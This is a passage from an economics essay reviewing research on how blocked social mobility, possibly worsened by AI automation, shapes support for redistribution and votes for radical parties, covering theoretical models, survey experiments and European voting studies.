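The swing is so large because 44% of families are identical and all change their minds together. In a real population, incomes vary more, and fewer people are close to the cutoff.

### When income comes from inherited capital

A more realistic version uses the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. It assumes that

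ln y′ = β ln y + a random shock

where y is a family's income, y′ is its income in the next generation, and β measures persistence. If β is 0.4, a family with an income 10% above another's can expect its children's income to be about 4% higher. Expected income is then proportional to y^β, which is concave as long as β is less than 1.

A family opposes redistribution of next period's income if its own y^β is above the average of y^β. For a lognormal distribution, this is true of the fraction

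1 − Φ(βσ/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of log income and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ at 0.8, the share opposed is about 44% when β is 0.4, and about 36% when β is 0.9. So a very large loss of mobility changes the votes of 8% of families, compared with 44% in the three-income example. However mobile the society, the share opposed never exceeds half.

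Even so, 8% could decide an election. Bénabou and Ok estimate that, because richer Americans take more part in politics, the deciding voter is almost certainly above the 55th income percentile and probably above the 60th. If that voter were exactly at the 60th, opponents of redistribution would need only 40% of families. They would win at a β of 0.4 and lose at 0.9, with the result changing at about 0.63.

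These figures hold inequality fixed, so the random shocks must get smaller as persistence rises. If the shocks stayed the same size, raising β from 0.4 to 0.9 would raise σ from 0.8 to about 1.7, making incomes much more unequal, and the share opposed would fall to about 22%.

The lognormal also has a weakness as a description of fortunes, because very large values are rare in it. Benhabib and Bisin (2018), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, class it as thin-tailed, in contrast to the thick-tailed Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the share of families above a given income is inversely proportional to that income raised to a power α, so a smaller α means more very large incomes. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, the share opposed would be (1 − β/α)^(α/β). The next table compares the two distributions, using an illustrative α of 1.5.

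| Persistence (β) | Opposed, lognormal with σ = 0.8 | Opposed, Pareto with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 19% |

In the bottom row, expected income is proportional to present income, so only families already above the mean oppose redistribution. An economy in which people live on inherited capital could come close to this. Earnings from work are concave in parents' income partly because education has diminishing returns, but a share pays the same dividend whether its owner holds one or a million. If all families earned the same rate of return and passed on the same proportion of their wealth, f would be a straight line, and families below the average would have no reason to expect to rise above it. If large fortunes earned higher returns than small ones, f would curve upwards, and some families slightly above the average would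 also gain from redistribution.

On this account, support for redistribution would grow as Trammell's "wealth churn" ended. Giving everybody a stake in capital could reduce that support again by narrowing the gap between most families and the mean. But the model covers only financial gains and losses, and very wealthy people might have enough political influence to defeat a large majority.

Economists don't yet know whether automation will reduce mobility, so those who model it have to make an assumption. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), households switch between low-skilled and high-skilled work. In the main scenario, automation makes moving up rarer and moving down more common, which leaves only about 31% of households high-skilled. Low-skilled households that own capital are partly protected because they receive some of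 the gains from automation. Bayraktar chose the strength and direction of the effect on mobility instead of estimating them, and describes the main scenario as a stress test. When automation instead helps households move up, consumption, output and capital are all substantially higher.

### Redistribution as insurance

So far, we have assumed that voters care only about their expected income. But a middle family in the three-income example has a 38.5% chance of dropping to $16,000, and it may accept a lower expected income to avoid that risk.

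Economists measure this willingness by a coefficient of relative risk aversion. People with a coefficient of zero care only about the average income they can expect. People with a coefficient of 1 would dislike losing half their income as much as they would like doubling it. A middle family with a coefficient of 1 would value its gamble, which pays $45,625 on average, the same as a certain income of about $35,300. Redistribution would guarantee it $41,870, so it would vote in favour.

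Bénabou and Ok calculated that middle families in this example oppose redistribution only if their coefficient is below 0.35. In a second version, where the chance of reaching the top is 38.5%, the limit rises to 1. Most estimates economists use lie between 0.5 and 2.

This weakens the case that blocked mobility must change votes. If everyone in the three-income example has a coefficient of 1, the same 77% of families favour redistribution before and after mobility falls. The fall doesn't change their votes because they already supported redistribution.

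Bénabou and Ok also looked for the effect in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They divided families into ten income groups and used movements between groups from 1969 to 1976 to project incomes 7, 14 and 21 years ahead. The table gives the income percentile below which families would gain from redistribution, so a higher number means more support.

| Risk aversion | Present income | 7 years ahead | 14 years ahead | 21 years ahead |
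|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 54.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.10 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| 0.25 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.50 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 81.3 |

If people don't mind risk, a bare majority of 51% would oppose redistributing the incomes people would have 21 years later. But that majority disappeared when Bénabou and Ok used five-year average incomes, which reduces errors in the data. The cutoff was then 52.9, so opponents fell just short of half. With a risk aversion of only 0.5, support for redistribution grows as people look further ahead, because their incomes have more time to fall. Income movements between 1979 and 1986 gave similar results.

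Bénabou and Ok concluded that in the United States, demand for insurance probably outweighs the hope of rising. The abstract of an earlier version (1998) had called the effect of this hope a significant feature of the data and did not mention insurance. The insurance motive also fits Ravallion and Lokshin's Russian survey, in which expecting a decline increased support for redistribution most among people who were well-off at the time.

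These estimates may be too low for some voters because the model predicts a family's future income from its present income alone. It gives the same prospects to a graduate who stacks shelves for a summer and a colleague who has done so for thirty years. In reality, students, apprentices and junior staff often have low incomes but good reasons to expect much higher ones. Their opposition to redistribution could depend far more on hope than the average family's does, and a shortage of entry-level jobs would affect them first. The supermarket graduate is one of them. Before her several hundred rejections, her wage was a poor guide to her likely earnings at forty, but it is a good guide if she now expects to stay at the supermarket.

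She would also want insurance more if she thought AI might take the jobs above hers. But blocked mobility can reduce demand for insurance too, because people at the top who cannot fall have nothing to insure against. In the variant above, halving the exchange halves a top family's chance of losing its place.

### Laboratory tests

In real elections, it is hard to separate the effects of hope, fear and party loyalty. Checchi and Filippin (2004), in *An Experimental Study of the POUM Hypothesis*, put the same people through a series of situations with different mobility processes. They varied how concave the process was, how much mobility there was, how unequal incomes were, and whether participants knew their own income. The hypothesis held under several specifications, even after they allowed for lasting differences between individuals, but they could control only partly for participants'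 dislike of risk and inequality.

In *Effects of Income Mobility and Tax Persistence on Income Redistribution and Inequality*, Agranov and Palfrey tested the requirement that policies last. In their two-period experiment, tax rates were lower only when there was both income mobility and a "sticky" tax that carried over into the next period. If this applies outside the laboratory, a loss of mobility should affect people's views on a constitutional limit or a long-term tax reform more than their views on a one-off payment.

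These experiments show that people can respond to their prospects roughly as Bénabou and Ok's theory requires. But the experimenters built the rules of mobility into the game, while voters outside a laboratory have to find out their chances for themselves.

### How families learn whether effort pays

Piketty (1995), in *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics*, started from a pattern in election surveys from six countries between 1949 and 1966. The table gives the percentage of voters who chose left-wing parties, averaged over those surveys.

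| | Parents had low incomes | Parents had high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Voter has a low income | 72% | 49% |
| Voter has a high income | 38% | 24% |

People who have moved up or down vote somewhere between those who stayed rich and those who stayed poor. If people voted only according to their present income, the two columns would be the same. Hope of rising cannot easily explain the difference, because in Bénabou and Ok's model two families with the same present income have the same prospects, whatever the grandparents earned.

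Piketty's explanation is that families draw different lessons from their own histories. In this model all voters have the same aim, to help children born into poor families, and disagree only about how well taxes would achieve it. A child's chance of a high income is

- π₀ + θe if the parents were poor
- π₁ + θe if the parents were rich

where e is the child's effort, θ is how much effort pays, and π₁ − π₀ is the advantage of a rich background. Voters who think background matters a great deal want high taxes. Those who think effort matters a great deal want lower ones, because they expect taxes to discourage it.

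Families may never discover the true values, even after many generations, because each family sees only the results of the effort it actually makes. Suppose that π₀ is 0.1 and θ is 0.4, but one poor family believes that both are 0.2. Since its members think effort makes little difference, they set theirs at 0.5 and expect a success rate of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 30%. Their true success rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 30%, so they see no evidence of their mistake. A second poor family, with the correct beliefs, thinks effort raises the chance of success twice as much, so it makes twice the effort and succeeds 50% of the time.

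The first family could learn the truth by working much harder for a generation or two, but it sees no reason to make that sacrifice. Over time, families like it are more often poor and vote for the left, while families like the second are more often rich and vote for the right. Socially mobile voters come from both kinds of family, so their votes fall in between. The discouraged family is sometimes right, since under other conditions the hard workers would be wasting their effort.

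Families can also learn by watching others. Piketty found that this rules out some extreme disagreements but leaves many others, because a family cannot tell how much its neighbours' opinions reflect evidence and how much they reflect earlier beliefs.

Piketty cites Italian data in which more than 80% of voters with left-wing parents voted for the left, whatever their class and whether or not they had changed class. The model implies this pattern, but parents could also produce it by passing on their party loyalties, without anyone drawing conclusions about effort.

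The two theories differ on why blocked mobility might change a person's vote. In Bénabou and Ok's model, a voter switches because she now expects to gain more from redistribution, and she would switch back if her prospects recovered. In Piketty's, she switches because her beliefs about how society works have changed, which could happen even if her own income were secure. Piketty's account is closer to the results of Day and Fiske's experiments, where a weaker belief that effort is rewarded mattered more than pessimism about one's own future.

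In Piketty's model, the lesson people draw from a setback depends on what they believed before. After several hundred rejections, the supermarket graduate might decide that effort is useless, that employers favour people with better connections, or that she should have studied harder. If she decides that effort is useless and stops applying, she will not find out when junior hiring recovers. Piketty suggests that whole countries can get stuck in a similar way, and that Americans may still believe more strongly in effort than Europeans do because mobility was different in the nineteenth century.

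This account assumes that the chances of success stay the same while families learn about them. Piketty acknowledged that beliefs would not settle if the chances kept changing. If AI altered the rewards for effort within a few years, parents who had seen study and hard work lead to success could keep recommending them to their children after the chances had changed.

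## What happens when people learn that mobility is low

In Piketty's model, families judge whether effort is rewarded mainly from their own history. In survey experiments, economists instead tell a random part of the sample that poor children rarely become rich, then ask everybody what the government should do. The information usually makes people more pessimistic about mobility, but on average it hardly changes the policies they want. *Don't Stop Believin'* (Schwarz and Warum, 2023) describes this as the consensus, citing a 2021 meta-analysis by Ciani, Fréget and Manfredi of experiments that gave people information about inequality. Researchers disagree about why policy preferences change so little, and their explanations have different implications for politics.

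### What people believe before they hear the news

In 2016 Alesina and colleagues put their ladder question to about 12,600 people in five countries. The table compares measured mobility with the average answers of people who had not yet received any information. Figures are per 100 children born in the poorest fifth of families.

| Country | Reach the richest fifth (measured) | Reach the richest fifth (believed) | Stay in the poorest fifth (measured) | Stay in the poorest fifth (believed) |
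|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.8 | 11.7 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| United Kingdom | 11.4 | 10.0 | 30.6 | 37.8 |
| France | 11.2 | 9.1 | 29.2 | 35.3 |
| Italy | 10.4 | 10.1 | 27.3 | 33.6 |
| Sweden | 11.1 | 9.2 | 26.7 | 32.0 |

Americans greatly overestimated a poor child's chance of reaching the top, but were about right on the chance of staying at the bottom. Europeans overestimated the share of poor children who stayed at the bottom by five to seven percentage points. Small differences between countries mean little, because the British and Swedish figures cover only sons and the French ones are estimates based on education and occupation.

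Individuals' estimates were much less accurate than these averages suggest. The typical American's estimate of the chance of reaching the top was off by 10.4 percentage points. People tended to be more optimistic in American states where mobility was lower, and respondents with low incomes or no degree were more optimistic than richer and better-educated ones. If people are this poorly informed, mobility could fall a long way before they noticed, and they could also lose faith in it even if it had not fallen.

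People in all five countries thought hard work helped poor children leave the bottom fifth and reach the middle. Few thought it made much difference to their chances of reaching the top.

### More pessimism, little more redistribution

Alesina and colleagues then showed some respondents two short animations, one presenting a poor child as extremely likely to stay poor and the other presenting a rich child as extremely likely to stay rich. The animations contained no figures, because the same message had to suit five countries and push everyone's beliefs in the same direction. The researchers acknowledged that this approach may have misled Europeans who were already too pessimistic about mobility.

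People who saw the animations expected 9.7 more poor children in every hundred to stay at the bottom. Much of this effect lasted at least a week, shrinking from 9.3 to 5.7 among the 815 Americans who also answered a second survey then.

The researchers measured policy views by averaging answers to nine questions on taxes, spending and the role of government, after putting them on a common scale. Average support for redistribution rose by 0.013 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Only left-wing respondents showed the increase in support that the paper's abstract attributes to pessimistic information. Their support rose by 0.052 standard deviations, about 15% of the existing gap between left and right.

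Left-wing respondents wanted to spend an extra 0.8% of the government's budget on education and health. The share who called unequal opportunity a very serious problem rose by 10 percentage points. But the animations did not detectably increase their support for higher income taxes on the rich or more spending on the safety net. This makes some sense, as the animations were about children's chances, and schools are a more obvious remedy for those than unemployment benefit. Pessimists tend to favour higher top tax rates and a larger safety net than optimists do. Since the animations did not produce that difference, it probably comes from other ways the two groups differ.

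Right-wing respondents became just as pessimistic about mobility, but their support for redistribution rose by only 0.006. Large majorities on both sides said that unequal opportunities for children would be a bad thing, but the two sides disagreed about the remedy. Close to 60% of the right, compared with 20% of the left, thought that lower taxes on companies and the wealthy would do more to equalise opportunities than higher taxes to pay for programmes for the poor.

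Alesina and colleagues therefore attribute the split to views of government. About 80% of right-wing respondents held at least one of four negative views of government. After seeing the animations, right-wing respondents were also about 5 percentage points less likely to think the government had the tools to reduce unequal opportunities. People who see low mobility as a failure of government may well want less government.

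The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four negative views are preferences for limited intervention and lower taxes, so the measure partly overlaps with the opposition to redistribution it is meant to explain. The researchers also did not vary trust experimentally, and people who distrust the government differ from others in many ways.

### A test that bypasses the government

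If distrust of government is the main obstacle, people who learn that mobility is low should still become more generous when they can give money directly. Fehr, Müller and Preuss (2020) tested this in *Social Mobility Perceptions and Inequality Acceptance* with about 2,500 members of a German survey panel. They told half the participants how often people actually move between the poorest and richest quarters of the income distribution. Recent estimates for Germany suggest that about 15% of sons from the bottom quarter reach the top, and about 10% of sons from the top quarter fall to the bottom.

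Everyone then made a series of choices about how much money they and an anonymous panel member would get. They could choose €10 each or an unequal split, such as €12 for themselves and €5 for the other person. The researchers later paid out the choices of 250 randomly selected people.

The information made people 0.18 standard deviations more pessimistic about mobility but did not change how they divided the money. On a ten-point scale of generosity towards someone who would get less than the decision-maker, the 90% confidence interval for the change was −0.18 to 0.26. The game was sensitive to changes in generosity, because people gave up less for a recipient they knew was among the richest tenth of the panel. Learning about low mobility did not strengthen that reaction.

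Views on policy did not change either. The confidence interval was −0.10 to 0.05 for redistribution and −0.06 to 0.09 for education spending. Fehr and colleagues calculate that this rules out effects larger than about 1% and 3% of the respective answer scales. But the intervals are equally wide even though one scale had eleven points and the other five, so the units may be standard deviations rather than scale points. If so, the effects that can't be ruled out are somewhat larger, but still small.

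Trust in the federal government made no detectable difference to how people responded. The average effect was close to zero, as it was in the five-country study. The German data show no sign that the left reacted more strongly than the right, although a difference as small as the one Alesina and colleagues found would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

### Who accepts the news

Fehr and colleagues suggest that people did not connect low mobility with luck or unequal opportunity. In the German sample, people who attribute success to luck were no more pessimistic about mobility than people who attribute it to effort, even though nobody chooses their parents. Many respondents may have assumed that children from rich families do well because they work harder or make better choices.

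About 35% of the sample fully agreed that people should keep what they earn through work, even if some end up richer than others. This group's beliefs about mobility hardly changed, although they should be the most troubled to learn that success depends on parents. Those who became more pessimistic were mostly people who already wanted more redistribution. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further study.

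Schwarz and Warum found a similar mismatch by income. They showed an Austrian version of the animations to half of a sample of 4,200 people. The main analysis covered the 2,772 people in the full sample who passed an attention check. On average, those who saw the animations expected 5.3 more poor children in every hundred to stay at the bottom than those who didn't. Richer respondents accounted for most of the change. Schwarz and Warum then found the same pattern in the American data of Alesina and colleagues and in the German data.

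| Change in belief | High-income respondents | Low-income respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Austria: poor children expected to stay at the bottom, per 100 | +8.6 | +1.7 |
| United States: same question | +9.9 | +5.4 |
| Germany: belief in mobility, in standard deviations | −0.37 | −0.11 |

The pattern did not hold everywhere. Results for France and the United Kingdom seemed to point the other way, though those samples were smaller.

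Schwarz and Warum think that poorer people have a reason to keep believing in mobility, because the belief motivates them to work and to encourage their children. Their data partly support this. Low-income respondents resisted the news that poor children stay poor, but accepted as readily as anyone else that rich children stay rich. Poorer people over 55 without children, who have less reason to hold on to the belief, changed their minds roughly as much as richer people did.

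Richer respondents accepted that mobility is low but had less to gain from acting on it, since low mobility reduces their need for insurance. There was weak evidence that they became less willing to support an inheritance tax without exemptions. Support for a wealth tax was more than 10% higher among people who saw the message, including those with high incomes, so self-interest cannot fully explain the responses.

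These findings cast some doubt on the claim that blocked mobility will turn people against inequality. The people with most to gain from redistribution may be the slowest to accept that they are stuck. The graduate working in a supermarket needs some hope to write her next job application, so she has a reason to discount bad news about her chances. If she stopped applying, she would no longer have that reason and might change her mind quite suddenly.

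### Facts compared with arguments

The ladder question and the animations are about relative mobility, but voters might care more about absolute mobility. In *Movin' on up? A survey experiment on mobility enhancing policies*, Barton and Pan (2021) gave one group of Americans accurate figures on relative mobility and another group accurate figures on absolute mobility. The 2,399 participants were online workers who were younger, better educated and less often Republican than the population. Each guessed the figures before seeing the true ones. Neither kind of information changed support for any of six policies, compared with a control group that learned about recycling.

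However, accurate figures would be good news to participants who had underestimated mobility. The absolute figures also showed that most children from the poorest fifth earn more than their parents did, while most from the richest fifth do not. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the effects of pessimism than the animations were.

Other groups read an argument of about 160 words that a particular policy would improve mobility. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.29 for housing vouchers that help poor families move to middle-class areas, 0.19 for cash assistance and 0.16 for universal pre-kindergarten. Arguments for a higher minimum wage, tax credits for married parents and lower immigration had no significant effect. When participants were given the chance to write to their senators at the end, those who had read any argument except the one on immigration were more likely to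 mention mobility, inequality or poverty, by up to 14 percentage points, but those who had only seen figures were not.

The arguments persuaded mainly independents and Republicans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of government makes conservatives impossible to persuade, although the result may partly reflect participants guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. It fits better with the idea that people can worry about mobility without knowing what would improve it. If so, a politician who offers a specific remedy might change more minds than bad news alone.

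### When the news is about oneself

Unlike these experiments, which gave people information about society, Weber (2023), in *Experience of Social Mobility and Support for Redistribution*, told people about their own mobility. She expected them to show the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. This meant that people who had moved down would conclude that society offers little mobility, while people who had moved up would credit their own efforts and not change their view of society.

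Weber looked at surveys from 26 countries between 1987 and 2009. Her estimates imply that people who ranked their job below their father's had about 14% higher odds of wanting the government to reduce income differences than people who ranked the two equally. People who thought they had risen did not differ from those who thought they had stayed level. When Weber instead measured mobility by comparing the typical pay of the two occupations, she found no relationship with policy views. People's beliefs about their own mobility may therefore matter more to their policy views than their actual mobility does.

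In a 2021 experiment, 1,100 Americans reported their own and their parents' occupations, and how much social mobility they thought they had experienced. The researcher calculated an objective mobility score from the typical education and income of people in each occupation, and told a random part of the sample their scores. The rest served as a control group and read about the lengths of two rivers.

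Among people who learned that they had done less well than they thought, support for taxing the rich rose by 13 percentage points, on Weber's calculation, and support for spending on the poor rose by 5. They also rated mobility in America 7 points lower. They did not expect to gain any more from redistribution, so self-interest does not explain the change. People who received good news did not change their views.

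These results are fragile. The main analysis covers only about 590 people who believed the information and spent at least eight seconds on the page. Four of the six measures of support for redistribution showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. When Weber used the size of the surprise, not just its direction, the effects on policy views disappeared. Some people who received bad news had still risen, but by less than they had thought.

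If the asymmetry is real, being blocked and falling could have different political effects. The supermarket graduate might blame the system if her parents were engineers. If they worked in shops, she has stayed at their level, and nothing in Weber's surveys suggests that she would want more redistribution than people who rose. Weber argues that less movement in both directions may even reduce demand for redistribution, because fewer people have fallen.

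### Zero-sum beliefs

Blocked mobility might also lead people to think that when one person or group gains, another loses. The peasant villagers Foster studied held this zero-sum belief about wealth. It is correct for ranks but wrong for incomes in a growing economy.

Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva (2023), in *Zero-sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed Americans about their own and their ancestors' lives. People whose families had experienced less upward mobility tended to think in more zero-sum terms. People who thought this way were more likely to support redistribution and tighter limits on immigration. The evidence is correlational, and families may pass on both their outlook and their economic position.

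Still, it suggests one way averages could hide political change. Someone who thinks others are advancing at her expense might blame the rich, immigrants or the owners of AI systems. A survey only about taxes would miss much of this.

### A few minutes of information and years of rejections

The table compares the five experiments. The sample sizes refer to the main analyses.

| Study | Country | Sample | Information | Change in belief | Change in preferences |
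|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues | France, Italy, Sweden, UK, US | 8,585 | Animations without figures | 9.7 more poor children per 100 expected to stay at the bottom | None on average, small rise on the left |
| Fehr and colleagues | Germany | About 2,500 | True chances of moving between the bottom and top quarters | 0.18 standard deviations more pessimistic | None |
| Schwarz and Warum | Austria | 2,772 | Austrian version of the animations | 5.3 more poor children per 100 expected to stay at the bottom | Mostly none, more support for a wealth tax |
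| Barton and Pan | US | 2,399 in nine groups | True figures on relative or absolute mobility | Not measured afterwards | None |
| Weber | US | About 590 | Own mobility compared with parents | After bad news, mobility rated 7 points lower | After bad news, more support for taxing the rich and helping the poor |

In the experiments, only the information differed between the groups. A graduate who fails to find a career may learn that mobility is low, but she also has less money, may have moved back in with her parents and perhaps has friends in the same position. If she comes to favour higher taxes on the rich, any of these could be the reason.

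But the German confidence intervals limit only the effect of a short message about strangers, not the effect of several hundred rejections on someone's views. The animations lost over a third of their effect on Americans' beliefs within a week, whereas job applicants get a reminder with every rejection. Applicants also learn about their own chances in the career they trained for, while the animations were about children born into poverty.

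Weber argues that if a short text can change people's views, real changes in mobility probably have a substantial effect. That may be right, but the text worked by surprising people, and someone who has been stuck for years is no longer surprised that mobility is low. She may have become angry, or she may have decided, like Piketty's discouraged family, that effort is pointless and stopped paying attention to politics.

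The experiments bear most directly on the third premise, that pessimism about mobility lowers tolerance of inequality. In the experiments by Shariff and colleagues and by Day and Fiske, the articles changed participants' general judgments of inequality and of the system. Across the five countries, the animations also raised the share of people who called unequal opportunity a very serious problem by nearly 5 percentage points. General disapproval thus seems easier to change than views on particular taxes and benefits. A discontented voter could support a party that promises to overturn the existing order without wanting any particular tax or benefit, but none of these experiments measured support for such parties.

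## Falling short of expectations and voting for radical parties

Hirschman's drivers became angry because they had expected to move. Two people in the same job may have expected very different lives, but surveys rarely recorded what today's adults expected when they were young. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) therefore estimated these expectations in *Disappointed Expectations*. They studied status discordance, the gap between the occupational status a person's background led them to expect and the status they reached.

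### Estimating what people expected

Kurer and van Staalduinen used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They scored occupations on a standard index from 16 to 90 that combines the typical education and income of the people in each job. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on earlier waves of the survey. It learned to predict people's scores from their father's occupation, education and year of birth, and from facts about themselves such as sex, region, citizenship and school grades at 15. For people who took part in 2018, they calculated

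gap = predicted status − actual status

Suppose the supermarket graduate lived in Germany, her background predicted a score of 50, and her job scored 35. Her gap would be 15 points, close to the standard deviation of 15.5.

She could have this gap even if her parents also worked in shops, because good school grades would raise her predicted score. The gap is therefore a closer measure of blocked mobility than a comparison with parents. However, the prediction ignores any degree she took later, so it probably understates the expectations of people who were the first in their family to graduate.

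The gap is also the algorithm's prediction error, which was typically about 15 points. Some of that error is disappointment, but some comes from facts missing from the algorithm's data, such as a doctor's son always having wanted to be a carpenter. Kurer and van Staalduinen therefore checked the measure against the careers that 409 mostly young respondents had said they wanted at 17. A gap based on those wishes rose by 0.62 points for each point of the predicted gap. People with larger gaps were also less satisfied with their lives, and the gap was about as strongly linked to satisfaction as income was.

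### The 2017 German election

The table compares the political behaviour of people whose gaps were one standard deviation apart, controlling for age, sex, education, income, employment, region and migration background.

| Behaviour | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Did not vote | +1.1 |
| Felt close to no party | +2.2 |
| Voted for a radical party | +1.8 |
| Voted for a mainstream party | −2.7 |

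About 14% of the sample voted for a radical party, so a difference of 1.8 points is roughly an eighth of that share. Most of the difference came from the radical right. Support for Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) was 1.3 points higher, while the difference for the radical left party, Die Linke, was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Education predicted AfD votes much better than the gap did.

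The mainstream right lost support among disappointed voters, but the mainstream left gained almost nothing. The Social Democrats would have been an obvious choice if disappointment mainly made people want more redistribution. Kurer and van Staalduinen think that disappointed voters blame the established parties as a group, because neither the government programmes favoured by the centre-left nor the markets favoured by the centre-right gave them the career they expected.

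### Who turns right and who turns left

Whether people voted for the radical right or the radical left depended on their background. The next table shows the difference in votes, again in percentage points per standard deviation of the gap.

| Father's occupational status | AfD | Die Linke |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| Middle | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| High | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The difference between people with low-status fathers and those with high-status fathers is statistically significant for both parties. People's own education showed a similar pattern. A gap of the same size added 2.5 points to the AfD vote among people without a degree and 1.0 among graduates, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

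Kurer and van Staalduinen explain the pattern by what each group has lost. A man whose father had a secure factory job may be drawn to a party that promises to restore the economy that provided such jobs. A lawyer's daughter may have a degree and still be unable to match her parents' standard of living. She competes with many more graduates than they did, and a job in the arts or the public sector may be satisfying but poorly paid, with little chance of promotion. Bringing back factories would not help her, so she may prefer a party that wants a different economic system.

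Data on people's worries partly support this explanation. Kurer and van Staalduinen found that a larger gap went with more worry about immigration among people without degrees, but with barely more among graduates. Worry about the economy rose with the gap about equally in both groups. The link with Die Linke seemed stronger among people who had lived in East Germany, where the party has deeper roots, so this pattern may not hold for radical left parties elsewhere.

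If AI mainly closes junior jobs for graduates, the newly disappointed will include many children of professionals, and these results suggest that some of them would move to the left.

Among women, the gap had no statistically clear association with voting for either radical party. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that women's gains over recent decades may reduce their disappointment, or that a father's job is a poor guide to what a daughter expects. Their main results held, though, in a smaller sample with information on mothers' jobs.

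### Separating a fall from where it starts and ends

Someone who falls from a professional family into a working-class job differs from other people in three ways: her origin, her destination and the fall itself. The fall is simply the difference between the other two, so an ordinary regression cannot separate their effects. Let O be the class of origin, D the class of destination, with higher numbers for higher classes, and let a vote depend on

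aO + bD + c(O − D)

where c is the effect of falling by one class. Rearranging gives

(a + c)O + (b − c)D

We can estimate only the two sums in brackets from the data. If they are −0.5 and −2 percentage points, falling might have no effect, with a = −0.5 and b = −2, or falling one class might add 1 point, with a = −1.5 and b = −1. Both versions give the same prediction for every voter, so no amount of data can show which is right.

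The German estimates have a similar problem. Kurer and van Staalduinen controlled for education and income, but not for people's current occupational status. People who fall far short of their expectations usually have lower-status jobs, and people in such jobs might vote for the AfD whatever they had expected.

Gugushvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2025), in *Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Western Europe*, used a diagonal reference model. In a table with parents' classes as rows and children's classes as columns, people who stayed in their parents' class lie on the diagonal. The model treats their votes as typical of each class and assumes that a mobile person's vote would, without any effect of moving, be a weighted average of the two classes:

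log odds of a far-right vote = w × u(origin) + (1 − w) × u(destination) + γ + controls

Here u is the log odds of voting for the far right among people who stayed in a class, w is the weight of the origin (between 0 and 1), and γ is the effect of the move. The odds are the chance of voting for the far right divided by the chance of not doing so.

The data cover 65,193 voters in 12 Western European countries from 2002 to 2010. The model has three classes: managers and professionals, an intermediate class, and the working class.

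| Parents' class | Own class | Voted for the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Professional | 2.6% |
| Working | Professional | 3.5% |
| Working | Working | 6.1% |
| Professional | Working | 6.9% |

Before controls, the estimated w is 0.49, so the expected far-right vote among people who fell from the top class to the bottom is about halfway between 2.6% and 6.1% on the log-odds scale, or 4.0%. In fact, 6.9% of them voted for the far right, which makes their odds of doing so about 1.76 times as high as expected. The published estimate is 1.75 before controls and 1.55 after controlling for education, unemployment and other characteristics.

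The result depends heavily on w. People who fell voted for the far right only slightly more often than people whose parents were also working class. If people who fall fully adopt the voting habits of their new class, their expected vote is 6.1%, and the ratio drops to 1.14. The model rules this out because it gives origin the same weight for people who rise and people who fall. Each move between the top and bottom classes also has its own γ, so the estimate of w comes entirely from people who moved by one class.

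Gugushvili and colleagues found no clear effect on far-right voting from rising, or from falling by one class. They suggest that people who fall less far lose less status and security. But when they instead divided people into thirds by occupational status, smaller falls were also linked to far-right votes, so how far people must fall before the effect appears depends partly on how researchers define the classes.

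Even a strong effect on these voters would explain little of the far right's success. People who fell from the top class to the bottom were 2.9% of the sample, and 6.9% of them voted for the far right. They contributed 0.2 percentage points to its vote share, and less than half of that was above the model's prediction. The data end before much of the far right's recent growth, but the group would have to become far larger to decide elections by itself.

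### Broader evidence from Europe

A second comparative study, *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025), by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser, covers 11 European countries. According to a summary in PoliSciData's *Downward Mobility Drives Far‑Right Support Across Europe*, people whose occupations had lower status than their parents' were more likely to vote for the far right, even after controlling for their level of status. Upward mobility made little or no difference. This asymmetry resembles the result of Weber's experiment, in which only people who received bad news about their own mobility changed their views.

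In a 2022 summary of an earlier version of *Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, Jacobs and Kayser reported no link between downward mobility and far-left votes. This is compatible with the German results, where only disappointed people from high-status families leaned towards Die Linke, because an average over all voters could hide that group's leaning.

Jacobs and Kayser also found that short-run economic shocks had little or no association with far-right support. In the project's early plans, they expected people who lost a job or income to turn to the left because it offers compensation, according to the UBC Institute for European Studies' *Intergenerational Occupational Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Europe*. Having lower status than one's parents is a different grievance, which unemployment benefits do not remove.

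### Culture, immigration and status loss

Many scholars think far-right voters are defending a national culture and that economic explanations miss their main motive. Data from Gugushvili and colleagues appear to support this view. Each additional point of hostility to immigration on a ten-point scale was associated with 1.47 times the odds of voting for the far right, so a three-point difference corresponded to roughly triple the odds, whereas feeling short of money made no clear difference.

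Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2020), in *When economic and cultural interests align*, argue that a strong link between anti-immigration views and far-right success is not evidence against economic grievances as a cause. Some voters may oppose immigration because they dislike cultural change and others because they fear competition for jobs or housing, and a far-right party can win both groups. Gidron and Hall (2019), in *Populism as a Problem of Social Integration*, also combine economic and cultural explanations, arguing that people may support radical parties on the left or right because they feel on the margins of society. Both a lost career and a changing culture could produce that feeling.

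If disappointment makes people hostile to immigration, and that hostility makes them vote for the far right, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process. Gugushvili and colleagues tested this route and three similar ones. An attitude can connect the fall to the vote only if people who fell hold it more strongly and people who hold it are more likely to vote for the far right.

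| Attitude | More common after a fall from the top class to the bottom? | Linked to far-right votes? |
|---|---|---|
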